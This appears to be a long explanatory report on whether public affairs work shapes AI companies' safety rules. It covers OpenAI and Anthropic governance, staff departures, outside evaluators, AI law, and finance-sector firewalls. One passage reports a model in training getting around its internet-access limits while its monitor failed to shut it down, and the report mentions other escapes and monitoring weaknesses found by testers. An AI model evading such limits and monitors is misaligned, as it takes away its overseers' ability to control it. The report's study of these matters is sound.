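Competition explains the revision better. A company that expected its next models to trigger a costly pause while its rivals carried on had an obvious commercial reason to drop the promise, and Kaplan more or less said so. OpenAI organises its public affairs differently, but its April 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Separating lobbyists from drafters would not have removed this competitive pressure.

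### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson would probably have known if public affairs regularly interfered with OpenAI's safety documents. He led transparency work on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he also helped draft the Preparedness Framework. According to a Chinese account of his resignation, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he said he led the drafting of the current version. The framework names no authors, so this is unusually specific information about who wrote it. In September 2026 he was advertising for a "safety transparency editor", which suggests that the safety team, not the press office, edited its own reports.

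Robinson resigned and explained why in the Atlantic on 3 October 2026, in an article titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care the technology needs. He argued that iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

Robinson gave an example from after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had already tightened its controls. A model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as it was designed to, and 新智元 adds that someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. In three and a half years, Robinson had not, as far as he knew, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wanted AI companies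 to work more like those industries, with several layers of protection against human error.

The two detailed Chinese accounts, from 新智元 and 爱范儿 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026), report no complaint from Robinson about lobbyists or the press office. He thought the problem lay in the culture, deeper than particular rules or laws, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". His essay is therefore not evidence that public affairs shaped the reports or the framework.

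The fact that he didn't mention publicists rewriting the reports is weak evidence that it didn't happen. He had supervised 12 reports and was willing to criticise his employer in a national magazine, so he would have had good reason to mention it. But he may have left it out because of confidentiality, or because he thought it minor next to the risk of a catastrophe. A launch deadline can also affect a safety report without anyone interfering, because it limits how much work can go into the report.

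OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, agreed with Robinson's main point, that safety practices which worked a year earlier no longer prevented serious accidents. Others questioned Robinson's motives. Some online commenters wanted departing employees to disclose how many shares they had held and sold, and a few suspected a marketing stunt before OpenAI's stock market listing. Robinson had disclosed that after resigning he hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to deal with the attention. Critics of a company also have publicity interests, though readers can allow for these more easily when they are disclosed.

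新智元 also connected the resignation with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers days earlier, but that link is speculation.

### Warnings that may serve the company

The cases so far involve a suspicion that companies play down the harm their products could do. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News in September 2026, considered whether companies might instead play it up. The chief executives of both companies had been saying their models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, shortly before the US midterm elections and their planned stock market listings.

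The analysis also suggested that it matters which dangers companies emphasise. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of threats to human existence pushed aside "safety-critical risks that exist today", such as the military use of AI. Companies might also be glad to avoid discussing mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres. If Shoker is right, publicity could affect which risks a safety framework covers, even if every threshold in it is strict.

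Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that people wanted to know AI was being developed safely. These replies are partly persuasive. Both companies had published frameworks about catastrophic risks by the end of 2023, long before these listings were close, so the timing of the listings can't explain the frameworks' focus on such risks. A training pause is also expensive. But an interest in publicity can lead a company to promote a sincere belief more heavily, and the AP's sources were mostly describing how much the companies publicized their views, and when.

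AI companies have been accused of self-interest both for hiding bad news about AI and for warning about it. WIRED's sources thought that OpenAI was hiding bad news about jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. In response to warnings like these, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators, eWeek reports. If silence and alarm both count as publicity, then publicity could explain anything a company does. Supporting that explanation requires independent evidence, such as an internal message or a finding that changed between draft and publication.

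### Comparing rules by who wrote them

No published study appears to have compared safety rules written by people who also did public affairs work with rules written by people who didn't. METR's comparison of safety policies, for example, covers what the policies have in common, not who drafted them. Most companies don't name the people who draft their safety rules, and Robinson's part in the Preparedness Framework became widely known only because he resigned.

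There are also so few companies to compare that an effect would have to be almost perfectly consistent to show up. Suppose researchers found ten companies with published frameworks, five of which gave rule-writers public affairs duties, and independent reviewers ranked all ten frameworks by strictness. If those five took all of the bottom five places, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because that would happen by chance only once in 252 rankings. But they would take at least four of the bottom five places by chance about 10% of the time, and at least three half the time.

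Successive versions of each framework would provide more data, although versions from one company are too similar to count as independent cases. To make the comparison possible, companies would have to publish the names and other duties of the people who worked on each version.

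## What safeguards exist at AI companies and in AI law?

Because AI companies rarely name the people who draft their safety rules, outsiders mostly depend on safeguards that take effect after the rules are written. For example, a board committee can stop a release that the rules would allow, and a state can fine a company for misleading the public about its risks. These safeguards can limit the damage if concern for publicity has weakened a rule, but they don't keep the rule's author out of the company's press and lobbying work. Most have had little public testing.

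### OpenAI's board committee

On paper, OpenAI's strongest safeguard is the board's Safety and Security Committee. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission). To do so, it needed California's attorney general not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can also require extra protections or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit it.

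That last power helps with all three degrees of overlap between rule-writing and public affairs, because the committee can hold back a model even if a badly drafted threshold doesn't cover it. For example, if the hypothetical employee's threshold covered only models that need no human help, the committee could still hold back a model that needed a hint. But the committee would first have to notice that the threshold was too lenient, and it gets much of its information from the company.

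The memorandum also requires directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Read literally, "any other interest" includes the company's near-term press coverage. The duty applies to directors but not to the employees who draft the rules. Sam Altman is both a director and the chief executive, and it isn't clear whether the duty still applies when he approves a rule as an executive.

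Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, can't sit on the company's board, although he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching terms, including the addition within a year of a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano took that seat in September 2026 and also joined the committee. He remained an adviser at the government centre that evaluates AI models, and the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal seems to apply to his government work, so it protects the government's evaluations but doesn't affect OpenAI's rules.

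The foundation's board can change the committee's authority if it gives the attorney general notice. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, reports that two directors who joined the company's board in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. The attorney general can go to court over a breach, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

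The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. In May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said it met no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but pointed out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted, or whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes that led up to the Hugging Face breach. The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time.

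Kolter's testimony was about releases, and there is no public example of the committee changing the wording of a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the committee "oversight" over material updates, but that could mean anything from a vote to a short presentation.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for its safety framework. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the officer received reports of non-compliance and told the board about serious ones. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Naming one officer makes it clearer whom to blame for a bad rule, but the officer may still speak for the company and can't easily win a disagreement with the chief executive.

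Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took the job in October 2024. He had a mild dual role when he defended the February 2026 revision in Time magazine, as Jakob Pachocki did in his briefing at OpenAI. Kaplan's stake as a co-founder probably matters more, because it gives him a larger financial interest in launches than most safety staff have.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the company's daily business. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors. The Institute of Medicine committee had roughly this kind of reviewer in mind, someone with no shares and no press duties. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

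The trust can now also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but has not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The same article gives a good reason to want an audit. Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give relevant attackers significant uplift, meaning that they make an attack noticeably easier. Those models might well have met the old threshold.

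A safety rule's new wording may be easier to test, and a company that wants to launch has a commercial reason to prefer it, regardless of publicity. An auditor could find out who wanted the change by asking for the earlier drafts and the comments on them.

### Freedom to speak for oneself

Some safeguards concern what an employee says in public. Dean Ball announced in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he would lead OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which works on both legislation and internal governance. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI would have "preapproval or editorial discretion" over the newsletter, his X account or his forthcoming book. He also said he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders, though he didn't expect to disagree starkly.

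Ball listed some exceptions. Legal barriers might stop him from commenting on a lawsuit involving OpenAI, particularly if he knew something about it that wasn't public, or on future products and other confidential plans. He also expected to adjust his tone to the new job, as he had at the White House, but wrote that these decisions would be his own.

These terms protect Ball's speech, and they may help the rules a little. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study came to believe the case they were assigned. An author who can choose which positions to defend, and drop one that looks wrong, is under less of that pressure. But the terms don't cover what Ball writes inside the company. If he drafted a strict internal rule and someone in the lobbying department wanted it softened, his editorial control over a newsletter would not help him. His manager still decides his pay and promotion.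 To protect the rules, a term would have to bar public affairs staff from editing or blocking internal drafts.

Ball's first post on the team's blog carries a disclaimer, like the one on the Harvard lecture, that the views are the author's own. It doesn't disclose that Ball also works on OpenAI's internal governance, the role that could create a conflict of interest.

### Would disclosure help?

A company could go further and disclose its authors' other duties. Disclosure takes little effort and is hard to object to, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which it made matters worse. Participants guessed the value of coins in a series of jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another participant, who could study the jar closely and knew that it held between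 $10 and $30.

Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. In the second group, the experimenters disclosed the adviser's incentive to some of the guessers and not to others. The average results were roughly these:

| What the adviser gained from | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
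| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

When the guessers knew about the conflict, they trusted the advice less and guessed about $6 below it instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the guesses still went up. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. They may also have felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found a similar pattern in estimates of house prices. Other studies have found conditions in which disclosure works better. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish their advisers at a cost to themselves. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid one if they would have to disclose it.

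In the coin-jar study, the advisers were strangers to the people they advised and had no reputation to lose, while someone who writes a safety rule may have to deal with the same reporters and researchers for years. Still, many people who rely on the rule are in a similar position to the study's guessers, because they can't inspect the model and don't know how much to discount what they read. A line disclosing the author's other duties would do little to help them.

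Sah and Loewenstein's result suggests that disclosure is better used to prevent conflicts of interest. If a company had to disclose that the person who wrote a safety threshold also runs its press briefings, it might well have someone else write the threshold.

### Outside reviewers and who pays them

Anthropic's February 2026 policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. The company wants reviewers who know AI safety research and have no major conflicts of interest, and it intends to show them the reports with few or no redactions. However, it picks the reviewers, so it also judges which conflicts are major.

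In an October 2025 review, METR (2025) described receiving redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report, then asking for more evidence that wasn't public. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR found the redactions justified on balance. The evidence for a later review included answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

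METR's reviewers can also see whether their comments had any effect. In May 2026, METR published both its original review of a section on automated research and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to amend the public report in the ways the update anticipated, and promised another review if the changes affected its opinion. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November.

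Review of unredacted drafts addresses the third degree of overlap, where public affairs has sign-off. A reviewer who has seen the unredacted draft can tell what the company removed and ask whether its stated reason justifies the cuts. Review works less well when one person holds both roles, because there is no stronger draft to compare with the final version. The reviews are also limited to Anthropic's risk reports and don't cover the thresholds in its policy.

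Anthropic can still keep a passage secret. The Next Web mentions an incident that stayed redacted even though Claude had read the account, rated the incident as important and advised that the company could publish it in some form. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it is hardly an independent reviewer.

The other difficulty is that evaluators may be paid by the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, generally asks these companies to pay a fair market price. Under its policy *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Any employee with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

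These rules are sensible, and stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published about the people who write their frameworks. But they mainly cover money. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, agents leaned towards their own side even when they received a flat fee, so banning payment by results would probably leave much of the bias in place. An evaluator who hopes for another contract, or for a job at the company, has no financial interest in the narrow sense. Apollo also takes policy proposals to governments, so an evaluator can have public affairs interests of its own.

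### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed the three over what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

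The researchers replied in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
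- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

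The three also denied leaking information about a new model design to the press. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The two accounts conflict most directly over whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI referred to "clear policies", but according to the letter, people were developing policies "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Both could be partly true, since a company can have a clear written rule on confidential information while managers tolerate looser practice until something goes wrong. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rule and its date, but it may also have evidence about the individuals that it can't fairly publish.

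Neither account mentions the press office or lobbyists, so the dismissals are not evidence that public affairs controls safety work. Whatever OpenAI's real reasons were, the dismissals could still weaken outside review, because an employee who doesn't know what is allowed will probably tell a reviewer less. The letter therefore asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* has sections on reporting outside the company and on retaliation, but it is meant for people who suspect something is wrong, whereas Korbak and Balesni described ordinary work.

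### OpenAI's terms for assessors

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company.

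Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's description of the terms of its work at OpenAI. A team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

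A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish information based on them only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that. The rule makes the position of staff clearer, as the letter had asked, but it also gives the company something close to sign-off over one kind of evidence. The terms Apollo has described don't rule out a communications manager having a say in what OpenAI confirms, which would weaken the protection.

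Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get access like an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of this promise. Researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that a developer might buy has reasons to stay on good terms with that developer, although refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", presumably waiting periods for people who move between an assessor and OpenAI.

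All of these assessors look at models, tests and monitoring. Their published assignments don't include finding out who wrote a threshold and what else that person does for the company.

### What the law requires

None of the three main laws and codes on frontier AI safety requires a company to separate the people who write its safety rules from its public affairs work. They mainly regulate what a company publishes and whether it keeps its commitments.

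| Law or code | Most relevant duty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
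| EU Code of Practice | Assign responsibility for risk, including independent assurance | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) forbids developers of frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The ban covers both press briefings and system cards, so it directly affects public affairs staff. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban.

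The exception covers only a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A spokesperson who has come to believe the company's case, as the debaters did, would easily meet the first condition. The second is more demanding, because a court could ask what a reasonable person with the same test results would have said. Even so, vague wording would make it hard to prove that a statement was false.

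SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and then penalises the company for breaking it, which makes every precise promise a legal risk. As a side effect, lawyers and press officers now have a good reason to read the draft before it is published, and the easiest way to make the framework and the company's public statements agree is to keep both vague.

OpenAI's two frameworks may be an example. The campaign Not For Private Gain calls the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. For instance, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, whereas under the newer document the company "may" seek their input. The campaign's lawyers note that OpenAI risks penalties if it breaks the newer document. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the legal minimum. Dividing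 the documents this way is reasonable, but it leaves the stronger promises in the one with less legal force, although a misleading statement about either could fall under the ban.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The ambiguous drafting helped the company, though nothing suggests it was deliberate.

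The law also bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Independent evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the protection might not have covered Korbak's conversations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act also lets the state sue over false statements, and it adds an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office has no track record yet, but a specialist office could in time learn to recognise a rule that sounds strict but requires little, which is difficult for an attorney general who handles everything from fraud to pollution.

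The European Union's code comes closest to addressing the problem. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing it, managing particular risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the whole process works. Whoever does the checking, perhaps the head of internal audit with outside help, reports the results to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body. Signatories also agree to give staff who assess and reduce risk enough independence and the right incentives to judge it without bias.

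In its published summary for the EU, OpenAI gives oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary and mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews, but doesn't name anyone responsible for assurance. The full version may name someone. Meta declined to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, the executive who announced this in July 2025, had run the department to which Facebook's content rule-writers reported.

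A regulator could argue that a risk assessor who reports to the head of public affairs lacks the independence that the code calls for. That argument would address the second degree of overlap, and perhaps the first. It would be hard to extend to someone who only drafts thresholds, because the code's wording on independence is about assessing and reducing risk, and a company could answer that its drafters do neither.

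## How do finance and data protection law keep such roles apart, and does it work?

AI law lets companies decide what other work the people who write their safety rules may do. Financial regulation and European data protection law, by contrast, bar stock analysts, bank risk officers and data protection officers from certain other jobs, because their judgements can lose their employer business. The evidence is best for analysts, because researchers can compare their advice with later share prices.

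### How banks used research to win clients

An investment bank earns large fees as an underwriter, organising a company's sale of shares to the public. The same bank may employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. By the 1990s, having a well-known analyst helped a bank win underwriting business. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys in which about 75% of executives who had taken their companies public said that the quality of the research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors in choosing an underwriter. Analysts who helped to win such business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. According to an internal Morgan Stanley memo that the press reported in 1992, the bank aimed for a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial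 comments about our clients".

Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991, and the 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts made for them within a year. Analysts at the lead underwriter made 112 of these, and analysts at other firms made 102. They compared each share's return with that of companies of similar size.

| Average return relative to similar companies | Underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another firm's analyst said "buy" |
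|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year the gap was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after allowing for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the advice. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, which is when a client would most want the help. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, "buy" recommendations for the bank's own clients did worse than the same bank's recommendations for other banks' clients, so weak analysts at a few banks can't explain the pattern.

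The smaller price rise on the day suggests that investors partly discounted the underwriters' advice, but not by enough, as with the guessers in the coin-jar experiment. However, *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008), which also looked at banks that only hoped for a company's business, found evidence that the market discounted conflicted advice properly.

The gap also does not prove that the analysts were insincere. A bank may win a client because it honestly values the company more highly than rival banks do. An analyst whose bank sold a share at $18 may also sincerely see it as a bargain at $14. Michaely and Womack therefore described their results to 26 finance professionals and asked whether sincere belief or strategy was the more convincing explanation. Strategy was chosen by 23 of them, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The poll is small and shows only what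 insiders suspected.

Emails are better evidence of motive. In December 1999 Henry Blodget, an internet analyst at Merrill Lynch, set a public price target of $300 for CMGI, whose shares then traded at $120 to $160. CMGI was a regular source of banking fees for Merrill. IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002) quotes one of Blodget's internal messages about the company: "This is going all the way to 5." By June 2002 the shares traded below a dollar.

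### The 2003 settlement and what is left of it

New York's attorney general made the Merrill case public in April 2002, and other regulators joined the investigation. A year later ten firms agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement, and two more accepted much the same terms in 2004. *Securities Research* (2012), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the first ten had to pay more than $1.4 billion. The regulators alleged that bankers had evaluated analysts, influenced their pay, helped decide which companies they covered, and implicitly promised clients favourable research.

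The settlement set terms for evaluations, pay and the choice of companies to cover, and it barred analysts from helping to win banking business. Its strictest term required a banker who wanted an analyst's opinion of a possible deal to ask through the head of research or with a lawyer or compliance officer in the room. Analysts and bankers could talk freely about anything unrelated to their work. The firms also had to physically separate the two departments and hire an independent monitor to check that the new procedures worked.

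Meanwhile, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory bodies had been writing rules for all firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, supervises their successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, in force since 2015, is the current version of those rules.

| Subject | Settlement as agreed in 2003 | Rule 2241 |
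|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Research and banking have entirely separate reporting lines | Bankers may not supervise or control analysts |
| Pay | Research and senior managers decide without bankers; accuracy must count significantly | Bankers have no influence; a committee without bankers reviews pay every year and considers how the recommendations performed |
| Budget | Senior managers set it without bankers' input or regard to banking revenue | Senior managers set it, except those who do banking work |
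| Contact | A chaperone or research manager for any discussion of deals | Each firm designs its own barriers |
| Draft reports | Bankers may not review them | Same, and other staff may check facts only in extracts without the rating or price target |
| Selling | Analysts may not help to solicit banking business | Same |

In 2010 a federal court removed the settlement's terms on reporting lines, pay and soliciting business, because the industry's rules already covered them. It kept the terms on budgets and physical separation. The firms also asked to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone, but the judge refused, finding the request counterintuitive and likely to undermine the separation between them.

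The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) announced on 5 December 2025 that the commission also consented to ending the settlement's remaining obligations, and the court approved. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks had argued that Rule 2241 permits harmless conversations as long as a firm manages the conflict effectively.

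Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the Wall Street Journal that ending the settlement could corrupt analysts again. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, replied in January 2026 in *Time to Move On*. He pointed out that the settlement bound only 12 firms, some of which no longer exist, while Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 others. He added that in 2014 analysts at several of the settlement firms had broken the rules on soliciting business, despite the chaperones. That is a fair point, although Cook runs the organisation that wrote the surviving rule. FINRA may also loosen that rule. It lists its research rules among those it wants to "streamline", and was still collecting opinions in the last quarter of 2026.

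### What the separation achieved

Analysts issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell" at one point in 2000, and 3 for every "sell" by June 2003. But GAO dates the start of the decline to mid-2000, two years before the first new rules, and share prices were falling for most of that time. A better test of the rules is whether analysts still favoured their own bank's clients over other companies.

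In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose bank had business with a company were no more likely than others to rate its stock favourably, but they were still reluctant to recommend selling. Banning bankers' interference seems to have curbed praise more effectively than it encouraged criticism, perhaps because an analyst can avoid an awkward verdict by recommending "hold".

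The longer study, *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017), covers 1998 to 2009 and separates the 12 punished banks from the rest. It counts merger advice and help with issuing debt as banking relationships, as well as share sales. It subtracts the median rating of all the analysts covering a company from each analyst's own rating, then compares analysts whose banks had a relationship with the company with those whose banks had none. If, to take an invented figure, the first group had been 0.20 points more generous on a five-point scale, an 81% fall would leave a gap of about 0.04.

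In a summary with the same title, Larocque (2017) reports that bias at the punished banks fell by up to 81% after the settlement and had disappeared by the end of the period. The remaining bias in the early years came from analysts the banks had employed before 2003, while their replacements showed none. At the other banks, both old and new analysts continued to favour clients. Those banks were subject to the industry-wide rules, which Corwin and colleagues call largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement.

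Corwin and colleagues think the punished banks changed because biased research had become more costly for them. The settlement's terms were also stricter than the industry's rules at the time, so the chaperones and separate budgets may have helped too. The same 12 banks faced both the penalties and the stricter terms, so nobody can separate their effects. This makes it hard to predict what will happen now that only Rule 2241 is left. The rule is stricter than those the study found inadequate, for example on budgets and on which companies analysts cover, but no bank has recently paid a penalty comparable to those of 2003.

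Kadan and colleagues found that "buy" recommendations became more informative after the reforms, but recommendations as a whole became less so. Many firms had replaced five grades with three, and neutral and negative ratings had become more common and less informative. Of the four studies GAO reviewed on this question, three found that investors learned no more from recommendations after the reforms than before.

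*Conflict or Credibility* goes further and argues that the old arrangement benefited the market because a bank's favourable research let it credibly pass on good inside information that securities law made too risky to state openly. This explains why some information might have been lost when that arrangement ended, but it is hard to reconcile with the poor returns on underwriters' recommendations in Michaely and Womack's sample.

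The gains may not have reached ordinary investors, who most needed them. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, done twenty years after the settlement, in which analysts' top picks improved only for professional investors.

Some of the bias may now come from analysts' hopes of working elsewhere, which a firewall inside a company does not address. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and might want to work for one. The analysts' forecasts for banks that could plausibly hire them were relatively optimistic at the start of the year and pessimistic at the end. This pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

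The firms mostly complied with the letter of the settlement. Examiners checked them 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found problems in eight cases, most of them minor. In one case, software meant to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months. Some people GAO interviewed pointed out that analysts and bankers could always talk outside the office. Analysts' pay could also still depend on the whole firm's profits, including those from banking.

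### Bank risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer measures how much the bank could lose and objects when the figure is too high. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, says in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that the officer should have no management or financial responsibility for any business line or other revenue-generating function. It also advises against "dual hatting", meaning that the finance chief, operations chief, chief auditor or any other senior manager should in principle not also serve as chief risk officer. Small banks may make exceptions if the two jobs are compatible.

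The officer also needs to be able to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Under the principles, the officer reports to the board or its risk committee and can meet them without executive directors present. The board approves the officer's appointment and dismissal. If the officer loses the job, the bank should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The principles are not law, but the European Union has put similar requirements into its banking rules.

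Studies of the 2008 financial crisis mostly support this. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored American banks on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

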